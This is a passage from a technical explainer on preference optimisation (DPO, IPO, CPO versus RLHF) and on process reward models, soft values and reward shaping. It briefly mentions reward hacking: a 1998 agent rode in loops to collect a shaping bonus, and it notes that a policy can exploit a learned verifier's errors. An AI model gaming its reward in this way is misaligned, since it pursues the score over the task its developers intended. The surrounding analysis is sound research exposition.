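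AuxDPO performed well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The model's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These comparisons don't include RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO helped because it came closer to the RLHF solution or for another reason.

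RLHF can also be the method with the weaker model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and scores each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
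|---|---|---|
| Policy can express π* | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot express π* | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

When the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons. When both the reward model and the policy are too limited, the better method depends on which limitation does more damage. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly, the two methods perform equally well.

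Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using a separate model of the same size as the ground-truth reward for harmlessness. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak. The models are small by current standards. The runs used online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training.

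The policy usually has the harder function to learn, because it must estimate how well each partial answer might end, while a reward model scores only the finished answer. In the earlier factorising example, a reward model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a policy has to find them.

This makes DPO need more comparisons, which is a disadvantage when data is limited. In a two-token task that Shi and colleagues constructed, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error of the learned reward shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n for a reward model that exploits this simplicity, but only d/n for DPO. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, k log d is about 92, so DPO needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The simple structure does not help DPO because the policy's estimate of how an answer will end also involves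 the other features. The proof covers only this task, but in the GPT-2 experiments, too, the separate reward model increasingly outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the training set shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000.

### Answers outside the pairs

DPO can also fail with a perfectly flexible policy if the comparisons leave out some answers. Suppose raters in the A, B, C example compare only A and B. At β = 1, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B is 1.36 times as likely as A. The target satisfies this, but so do policies that give C 90% of the probability or none of it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about IPO, where one missing answer leaves infinitely many optimal policies.

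RLHF has no data on C either, so its reward model has to extrapolate. If it gives C a reward of 0, the target is 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07. If it gives C a reward of 10, C gets more than 99.9% of the probability. Once the rewards are fixed, however, the target is unique. The KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates and needs no labels, so it constrains C's probability even though no rater saw C. DPO has no such term, and its loss uses the reference policy only on the two answers in each pair.

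This gap may be harmless in a very simple policy. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training on comparisons of A and B doesn't change C's score, and C ends with a probability of 0.10, almost the same as before. In a neural network, all answers share the same weights, so training on A and B can raise or lower C's probability.

In a 2024 paper, Song and colleagues argue that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only under a coverage condition. For every policy that the model could represent, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) must stay below some fixed number for every answer y. Their counterexample is an implicit reward that is close to the true reward but belongs to a policy far from the reference. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that implicit reward.

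The paper's own example, which has three possible answers, shows that the coverage condition is not enough. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so no policy can make an answer more than three times as likely as the reference does. DPO still lowers the expected reward, because the comparisons are unevenly distributed and the policy is too limited.

Public datasets add a further mismatch because their answers often come from a model other than the reference. For such datasets, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference. This makes the recorded answers more typical of the reference but does not add comparisons for answers missing from the dataset.

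Online DPO collects new response pairs during training, but a person or a reward model must label them, and using a reward model brings back the component that DPO removed. Shi and colleagues show that with a suitable sampling scheme, the gradient of online DPO closely approximates that of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse as the rewards grow, and in their experiments RLHF had a clear advantage when they increased the reward scale. They also prove that this sampling scheme cannot make up for a policy that is too limited to express the target.

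### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It can therefore fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further. Razin and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference policy assigns three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose the answers are advice about a suspicious email: delete it, ignore it or click the link. Raters prefer deleting it to ignoring it, and no comparison includes clicking the link.

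| | Ignore it | Delete it | Click the link | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Policy 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Both trained policies make deleting the email three times as likely as ignoring it, so they have the same loss. But the preferred answer's probability has halved in the second policy, which mostly recommends clicking the link.

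This happens because gradient steps change shared weights. Preferred and rejected answers are often nearly identical, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer may also lower that of the preferred one, which is one explanation Im and colleagues mention. The comparison does not determine which answers gain the lost probability.

Some displacement is correct, however. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.5, people prefer B to A, but the RLHF target lowers the probability of both, B from 0.30 to 0.27 and A from 0.60 to 0.07, because C is better than either. More generally, for answers sampled from the reference, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. So if both answers in every pair come from the reference and the dataset is large enough to be representative, the average log-probability of the answers in the data must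 fall.

Even the preferred answers can lose probability on average. In the A, B, C example at β = 1, with pairs drawn from the reference, the exact target lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers by 0.08 and that of the rejected answers by 0.46. C gains a great deal, but A is so common that it wins 47% of all comparisons, including those against another copy of itself. A fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers therefore does not prove that DPO has missed π*, which depends on how far they fall and which answers gain.

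The size of some changes does suggest a fault. Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5. But for the token whose log-probability fell most in each answer, the most common change was around −10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens account for a large part of the fall in an answer's total probability. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers in its training data less likely.

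Their remedy penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers in a pair, with each probability adjusted for length:

λ ( log( ( π(y_w) + π(y_l) ) / ( π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l) ) ) )²

This penalty would distinguish the two policies in the email example. The first keeps the combined probability at 0.70 and is not penalised, while the second lowers it to 0.20 and is. In training, the penalty reduced displacement, mostly by restoring the worst tokens. Im and colleagues also report better scores for chat quality and general ability.

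However, the penalty does not recover the RLHF target. At β = 1 in the A, B, C example, π* lowers the combined probability of A and B from 0.90 to 0.66 because the reward shifts probability to C. Penalising that drop would keep the policy from reaching π*. The penalty is still a sensible precaution when nobody knows whether the unseen answers are better or worse than the seen ones.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

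Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO has a hidden assumption. They say it is valid only if the RLHF target gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) > −( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) / β

The condition fails if the reference policy gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the preferred one. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO then optimises a different objective from RLHF and can produce a policy that favours answers people dislike.

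The A, B, C example violates the condition at β = 2. People prefer C to A 88% of the time, but the reference policy makes A six times as likely as C. The target distribution assigns 0.44 to A, 0.36 to B and 0.20 to C, so A remains more than twice as likely as C. The condition holds only when β is below 2/log 6, about 1.12.

But the derivation of DPO still works at β = 2. The implicit reward difference between C and A is

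2 × ( log(0.199/0.1) − log(0.439/0.6) ) = 2 × (0.69 + 0.31) = 2

The predicted preference for C is σ(2), or 88%, which is the rate at which people choose it. With full data, this target therefore minimises the DPO loss, just as it maximises the RLHF objective. Substituting the reward into the Bradley–Terry model is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever order π* ranks the answers in. The result from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues does not require a particular order either.

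Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the rejected answer in these cases. They call this policy the optimal trade-off between reward and KL when RLHF produces it, but a failure when DPO does. The two policies are the same, so it is hard to see why the descriptions should differ. Their "undesirable solution space" contains policies that favour the preferred answer more than the reference does but still give it less probability than the rejected one. At β = 2, π* is in that space.

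They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak for the policy to escape, but the policy stays in the region because the optimum, π*, is there. The weight on a comparison that C wins does shrink as the policy approaches equal probabilities for A and C. At β = 2, it would be 0.03 when the two are equal, while a comparison that A wins would have a weight of 0.97. With people choosing C 88% of the time, the total push would be 0.02 towards C and 0.12 towards A, so training would return the policy to π*.

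The two methods can produce different policies if the data contain only one label per pair, which is the problem of unanimous comparisons discussed earlier. If C wins its only comparison with A, DPO keeps increasing C's implicit reward relative to A's. With enough training, C becomes more likely than A even at β = 2, while an RLHF policy with a moderate learned reward still favours A. Yang and colleagues describe the reverse failure.

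IPO does fail in the way they describe in this situation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that an IPO policy can have zero loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly if log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) is below −1/(2β). For C and A this log-ratio is −1.79. At β = 0.5, IPO raises it by 1 to −0.79 and stops there, which leaves A more than twice as likely as C.

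The argument identifies a real gap, but the gap is between human preferences and the target that DPO and RLHF share. Whether it is a fault depends on what the probabilities are used for. If A, B and C are the only possible answers and C is the best, a user would rather not get A 44% of the time. The requirement is less natural for long texts. If the rejected answer has 20 tokens and the preferred one has 200, and each token has a probability of 0.9 under the reference, the preferred answer is about 170 million times less likely purely because it is longer. A policy could almost always write long, detailed answers and still give that particular one a lower probability than the short answer.

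Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In the resulting loss, the implicit reward difference has to exceed an extra margin, which they approximate as

γ ( 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l) )

where γ sets the strength of the bonus. In the A, B, C example at β = 2, a γ of 0.14 is just enough to make C as likely as A. With whole-text probabilities, the margin would be enormous for long answers unless γ were tiny. The 200-token answer alone would contribute 1.4 billion times γ.

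Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational ability, when trained with CPO and 28.9% when trained with DPO. The gain is evidence that another target can be more useful than the standard one. It doesn't show that DPO missed the RLHF target, because CPO adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, and the same bonus would change the target of an RLHF run too.

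## What the score of a reasoning step means

Depending on the process-reward model (PRM), the score of a step can be the probability that the step is correct, the probability that the solution succeeds from there, how much the step changes that probability, or a measure of how much more likely training has made the step. These scores tend to agree on easy problems and can differ widely on hard ones.

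### A judgement that the step is correct

Early PRMs learned from human labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, next to a reference solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

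In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A step was positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was unclear, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. They used labels only up to the first mistake, so the step labels on a correct solution contain the same information as a label on the whole solution, and those on an incorrect solution add only the location of the first mistake.

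Stopping at the first error also avoids having to decide whether a later step that builds on a mistake can be correct. If a pupil writes "3 × 4 = 13" and then "13 − 2 = 11", the second line is sound arithmetic on a wrong number, and one could defend either label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines correctness by the position of the first error for this reason.

Even before the first error, whether a step counts as correct depends on the labelling instructions. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, a logical step is good even if it leads in the wrong direction. But a step that takes a lot of effort to verify is bad, so a true but difficult claim can get the same label as a false one. For systems that look up documents as they reason, *PRO-Step* (2026) requires a step to be both logically valid and supported by the retrieved text.

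If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25 give 0.18. The probability that the first error is in the third step is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. "Let's Verify Step by Step" ranked solutions by this product of scores.

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a PRM from GPT-4 and used it to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. In that comparison, training on step labels gave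 better results than training on outcomes at every dataset size. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the large PRM scored 72.9% and the large outcome model 63.8%.

The difference was much smaller in the earlier GSM8K experiment. When a reward model chose among 96 solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time if the model was trained on step labels and 14.8% if it was trained on outcome labels. Among solutions with a right answer, 3.5% contained a reasoning error with step labels and 4.4% with outcome labels, but the raters disagreed too often for this gap to mean much.

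### The chance of success from here

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic procedure. A second language model, the completer, writes several endings to the unfinished solution, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The step's label can be the share of endings that reach the right answer, or a hard label that is 1 if any ending does and 0 otherwise. The label therefore depends only on the answer key and the completer's ability.

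This label estimates a value, the expected result of continuing from an unfinished answer under a stated policy. The value of a step depends on that policy, but its correctness does not. A correct first line of a proof has a value of zero if the policy can never finish the proof, and the same line can have a high value under a stronger policy.

A wrong step can also have a high value. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer for two days. A human annotator marks the nonsensical step as a mistake, but a completer would almost certainly still reach 12.

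Hard labels mark more flawed steps as correct as the number of endings grows, because one right ending is enough. If the completer succeeds from a flawed step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one ending is right is 34% with four endings, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four endings, and less often with more. With 160 steps, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Their training data used eight endings from a smaller completer, so the 86% doesn't directly apply to it.

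PRMs trained on these labels still worked well. When choosing among 256 LLaMA2-70B solutions to each MATH problem, one PRM was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model. It also did better than a PRM trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. But the second comparison doesn't show that success rates make better labels than human judgements of correctness, because the human labels were for solutions by a GPT-4 model, which look different from LLaMA's, and the automatic dataset was four times as large.

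An outcome model can also learn values without a completer. In the GSM8K experiments, the outcome-supervised model learned to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the outcomes used in training only 77% of the time, probably because spotting a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. A step's correctness and its value therefore nearly coincided, but the experimenters warn that this may be specific to maths problems in which bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

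Step values can't be combined by multiplication, as correctness probabilities can. Suppose the chance of success is 0.9 after each of ten steps. The product, 0.35, is meaningless because each value already accounts for all the remaining steps. If the values are exact, the last one is enough to score the solution. Wang's team instead used the lowest step value, which lets low earlier estimates count in case the network's last estimate is wrong.

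### Progress

A step's value depends on both the step itself and everything before it. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.70, and a step in another solution raises it from 0.40 to 0.60. The harmful step has the higher value, because the chance of success after it is 0.70 rather than 0.60. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score the change, which is −0.05 for the harmful step and +0.20 for the helpful one. This change is the step's advantage, which PPO estimates with its critic.

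The labels again come from sampled endings and an answer key, and each one measures progress, which is the success rate after the step minus the rate before it. But the choice of completer, called the prover, matters more. If the prover is the policy in training, its advantages add nothing to what ordinary reinforcement learning already computes from the outcome. A prover that is too weak fails regardless of the step, and one that is too strong succeeds regardless of the step, so in both cases progress is close to zero for every step.

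A prover that gets K attempts and needs only one to be right succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the probability that a single attempt is right. For example, the policy might succeed 5% of the time from one candidate step and 15% of the time from another.

| Prover's attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
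| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

A good prover distinguishes clearly between the policy's steps and ranks them in roughly the same order as the policy's own chance of success after each one. It can even be weaker than the policy.

When a step only restates the question, a strong prover succeeds as often after it as before, so the step's value is high but its progress is zero. Setlur and colleagues also reject correctness as the test of a useful step, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer. Their position is reasonable if only the final answer counts, but much less reasonable for a tutor, whose pupil will learn the incorrect step.

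### The value that gives the target's next step

None of these scores refers to the RLHF target π*. The one that does comes from the average of exp(r/β) that a policy must in effect estimate at every token to match the target. To derive it for whole steps, add up the target probabilities of all answers that begin with the same steps. Each answer has probability π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, so the total for a given beginning is

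π*(beginning) = π_ref(beginning) × E_ref[ exp(r/β) | beginning ] / Z

where E_ref is an average over the ways the reference might finish. Dividing by the same expression for the beginning without its last step gives

π*(step | steps so far) ∝ π_ref(step | steps so far) × E_ref[ exp(r/β) | steps so far, step ]

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use this identity to sample from π* one step at a time without training the policy. If we put the average on the same scale as the reward, we get the soft value:

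V = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | steps so far ]

Suppose a solution starts with step L or step R, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. It reaches a right answer 80% of the time after L and 20% of the time after R. A right answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is 0.8 × e + 0.2 = 2.37 after L and 0.2 × e + 0.8 = 1.34 after R. The target therefore chooses L with probability 2.37/(2.37 + 1.34) = 0.64.

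| β | Soft value of L | Soft value of R | Target chooses L | Plain success rate used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| → 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

The last column shows how often the policy would choose L if we replaced the soft value with the plain success rate, which makes the weights exp(0.8/β) and exp(0.2/β). At β = 1 the replacement makes little difference, but as β shrinks, a policy guided by the success rate stops choosing R, while the target still chooses it 20% of the time.

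The two differ because they use different policies to finish the solution. The plain success rate uses the reference, so R scores low. When the target finishes the solution at β = 0.25, it succeeds 93% of the time after R and 99.5% after L. As β approaches 0, the target becomes the reference conditioned on a right answer, so it takes L 80% of the time, because 80% of the reference's right answers go through L.

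The soft value is the highest achievable value of expected reward minus the KL penalty, counted from that point on. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, criticise earlier methods that guided the reference with its plain success rate, because in general those methods don't reach π*. The plain rate is still the right guide for choosing a single step if the reference will then finish.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the soft value depends only on the plain success rate p, and one can recover p from it:

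V = β log( 1 + p (e^(1/β) − 1) )

p = ( e^(V/β) − 1 ) / ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

A developer can therefore train one network to predict the reference policy's success rate, p, and use it to compute the soft value for any β, as Zhou and colleagues do. A PRM that predicts success under a different completer doesn't supply the right p.

For other rewards, the average isn't enough to compute a step's soft value. Suppose one step always leads to a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first step has the higher average reward. But if the reference gives both steps equal probability and β = 0.25, the target gives the second a probability of 72%, because it puts more weight on endings with a reward of 1. Computing soft values in such cases requires learning the whole distribution of rewards, or at least the average of exp(r/β).

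### Soft values as training labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on soft values in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They sampled 16 endings for each step and applied the formula to the results, with β = 0.5 for one set of solutions and 0.1 for another. They labelled about 1.5 million steps in each set, which required about 24 million endings per set.

| Right endings out of 16 | Share that are right | Soft value, β = 0.5 | Soft value, β = 0.1 | Hard label |
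|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of Math-Shepherd label are extreme cases of the soft value. A very large β gives the share of correct endings, and a β close to zero gives the hard label. At β = 0.1, a step with one success in sixteen already has a fairly high soft value.

The soft labels improved accuracy by about 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH when the PRM chose among several solutions. Their closer link to π* can't fully explain this. The experiment ranked each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and the soft value always rises with the success rate, so a network that predicted either quantity perfectly would pick the same solution. The improvement over using success rates as labels must therefore come from how the network learns from noisy labels.

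The formula also assumes that the endings come from the reference. If they come from π* instead, the correct formula is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which gives more weight to failures. After step L at β = 1, π* succeeds 92% of the time. The corrected formula again gives 0.86, while the original would give 0.95. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps relabelling with an improving policy would have to move gradually from the original formula to the corrected one.

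### Log-ratios as step scores

The identity for the target's next step also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(step | steps so far) / π_ref(step | steps so far) ) = V(after the step) − V(before it)

The log-ratio of the two models therefore measures progress in soft value. In the L and R example at β = 1, the soft value at the start is 0.62, so L scores +0.24 and R scores −0.32. If the solution goes through L and ends with a right answer, the remaining steps add 0.14. The total is 0.38, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.62. *2D-DPO* (2024) derives the same sum token by token.

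No one has to label steps to compute these scores. The judgement comes from whatever produced the reward, such as raters' comparisons for DPO or an answer key for reasoning models. Every policy is the exact target for its own implicit reward, and *From r to Q* (2024) extends this result to single tokens. So one can compute the scores for any trained model, but they are only as good as the reward the model has actually learned.

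*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) turns this into a training method. It writes the outcome reward as a log-ratio of two language models and fits it to right-or-wrong labels on finished solutions. The fitted log-ratio also scores each step, without step labels. For any policy π, averaging π/π_ref over the reference's possible endings gives exactly the ratio for the steps so far, because the probabilities of the endings cancel. The running total of log-ratios is therefore the soft value of the model's implicit reward. On MATH, these scores outperformed the baselines, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further.

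This consistency matters because, as Rohatgi and colleagues show, small errors in separately estimated values can accumulate over a long answer. In their example, the reference writes a, b or c at random and the reward forbids c. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, that is about 524 instead of 500, while chance alone typically shifts the count by about 16. They prove that errors don't build up in this way if the estimates are the exact values for some reward, even a slightly wrong one, and log-ratios always meet that condition.

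*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools and deal with users. Sampling alternative endings is hard here, since an agent can't unsend an email to try another continuation. Random events that the agent doesn't choose, such as a database being offline when it sends a query, also change its chance of success. The log-ratios leave out the effect of these events, so they no longer add up to the reward minus the starting value. But each one is still the advantage of the agent's own action under the optimal policy.

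Progress advantage is a score for reasoning steps, computed from pairs of released models such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. In reported tests across five benchmarks and four model families, it beat scores based on the model's confidence and reward models trained for the purpose.

The result is useful, but the theory behind it applies to an exact π*, which a trained policy only approximates. Differences in tone and formatting between the base and final models also affect the log-ratio without helping the task. Oh and colleagues recommend a reference that is neither too close to the policy nor too far from it. Longer answers tend to have higher total log-ratios, because under π* the expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which is positive wherever the two models differ. Averaging per token removes this advantage.

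Their argument that the theory covers training with clipping but no KL penalty is weaker. It assumes that clipping keeps every probability within a small factor of the reference's, but clipping only limits how far the policy moves in one round. Even a small KL divergence wouldn't show that the policy is optimal for a KL-regularised reward.

### Steps on which the scores disagree

The table below compares the scores for four hypothetical steps with a right-or-wrong reward. All the success rates are for the same policy, and the log-ratio assumes an exact target at β = 0.1.

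| Step | Correct? | Success rate before | Value: success rate after | Progress | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the right number by an invalid argument | No | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.11 |
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| States a true fact that leads to a dead end | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| Makes the right start on a very hard problem | Yes | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 | +0.16 |

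The invalid argument gets the highest value and the most progress, although it is the only incorrect step. The right start on the hard problem has the lowest value but the highest log-ratio. At a small β, the log-ratio depends on the factor by which the success rate changes. The right start multiplies the success rate by five, and the invalid argument by three.

Someone marking homework needs the correctness column. Progress or the log-ratio is more informative for a developer who wants correct final answers and doesn't care about the reasoning. How each score affects a policy in training or search is a separate question, because there the policy responds to the score.

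### Labels and accuracy since 2025

Developers have several ways to avoid human labelling, and each produces different errors. *FreePRM* (2025) warns that automatic step labels take a lot of computation and can be noisy. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), FreePRM's own method derives provisional step labels from the final answer alone. In the face-mask example, this method would initially label the nonsensical sentence as correct.

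Formal verification tools can supply labels that don't depend on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that trains step verifiers in this way, but notes that a PRM is still a learned model, so a policy can exploit its mistakes. Formal tools also require steps that can be expressed in a formal language. In agent tasks, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers usually have to estimate its label from the eventual outcome.

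Tests on harder problems have exposed weaknesses in learned PRMs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports Zheng and colleagues' finding that existing PRMs usually failed to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than critics, which are general language models prompted to check a solution step by step. These findings concern models from 2024 but still influence how researchers evaluate new PRMs. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of laboratory protocols in biology, cites two such tests, ProcessBench and PRMBench, as a reason to compare trained verifiers with prompted critics.

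A critic can work through a step before judging it, which gives it an advantage over a PRM that outputs only a number. To check the line "847 × 63 = 53,461", a critic can write out 847 × 60 = 50,820 and 847 × 3 = 2,541, add them to get 53,361, and reject the line. A standard PRM has to detect the error in a single pass through the network.

Newer PRMs combine the two approaches. GenPRM, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes a rationale before it labels a step, and *PRO-Step* trains a PRM of this kind for reasoning with retrieved documents. The rationale identifies the error as well as lowering the score. The score still measures correctness, so even a flawless critique would give a true but useless step the highest score. A generative PRM also requires more computation because it generates text for every step it checks, while the PRM from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scores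 a whole solution in one pass.

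## How step scores change the policy

A developer can add step scores to the reward during reinforcement learning, or use them to choose between next steps while the model writes. Either use may help the policy reach π* sooner, or it may replace π* with a different target. The developer cannot tell which has happened from higher accuracy alone, because the new target may also produce more correct answers.

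### Adding step scores to the reward

In the L and R example, the reference policy succeeds 80% of the time after L, 20% after R and 50% overall. With a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target at β = 0.25 takes L with probability 0.79. The table shows what happens when a developer adds three different extra rewards.

| Extra reward | For L or R | For the ending after L or R | Total extra | Target takes L |
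|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Success rate after the step | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Change in a potential that is 0 at the end | 0.3 or −0.3 | −0.8 or −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.79 |
| Change in success rate, ending in the outcome | 0.3 or −0.3 | r − 0.8 or r − 0.2 | r − 0.5 | 0.80 |

π* depends only on the total reward of each finished answer, so one can test any scheme by adding up its extra rewards along an answer. Paying out the success rate gives every answer that starts with L an advantage of 0.6, even if it ends wrongly. The new target is right 99.4% of the time instead of 98.2%, but its KL from the reference rises from 0.60 to 0.81. On the original objective it scores 0.79, below the original target's 0.83.

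A potential is a function that assigns a number to every unfinished answer, and each step's extra reward is the change in that number. Summing these changes over a whole answer cancels the intermediate numbers and leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is zero at the end of every answer, all answers to a prompt get the same extra total, here −0.5, which does not change π*.

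Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such bonuses never change which policy is best. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal. In a 1998 experiment, for example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the bonus.

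The 1999 proof concerns policies that maximise reward without a KL penalty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers the soft values that determine π*. A potential lowers the soft value of every next step by the same amount, so the relative probabilities of those steps stay the same.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. Each step's bonus includes the current potential, and the next step subtracts it, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The potential must therefore be zero when the answer ends, because anything left over biases the total.

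When a developer rewards changes in a PRM's score, the added rewards usually don't cancel completely, because the PRM gives a finished answer a score of its own instead of zero. If that score always equals the outcome reward, the total reward doubles, which has the same effect as halving β to 0.125 (the last row of the table). If the score is sometimes wrong, its errors become part of the target distribution.

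### What a potential can still do

A bonus that cancels out can only change how quickly the policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimate of each state's value is the potential, so a good potential gives the learner a head start. The proof covers simple learners that keep a table of values, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks.

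For language models, the effect of a potential-based bonus depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole answer. The potential adds the same constant to the reward of every answer in the group, and subtracting the group's average removes it, so the bonus has no effect. In PPO, the potential supplies part of the value estimate, so the critic only has to learn the remaining error.

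This limits how much step scores can help when they leave the target unchanged. A solution that makes two good steps and then fails gets the same total bonus as one that fails from the start. To learn from the good steps, the algorithm has to credit each one before later steps cancel its bonus. PPO can use its critic to do this.

### Progress rewards in training

Setlur and colleagues also credit each step separately. A step's credit is

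success rate after the step under the current policy + α × the prover's progress on that step

where the prover is the model that finishes the solution to measure progress, and α is a weight. Later progress does not count towards an earlier step. If it did, the sum from any step onwards would be the outcome minus the prover's success rate before that step, and the scheme would only multiply the outcome reward by 1 + α.

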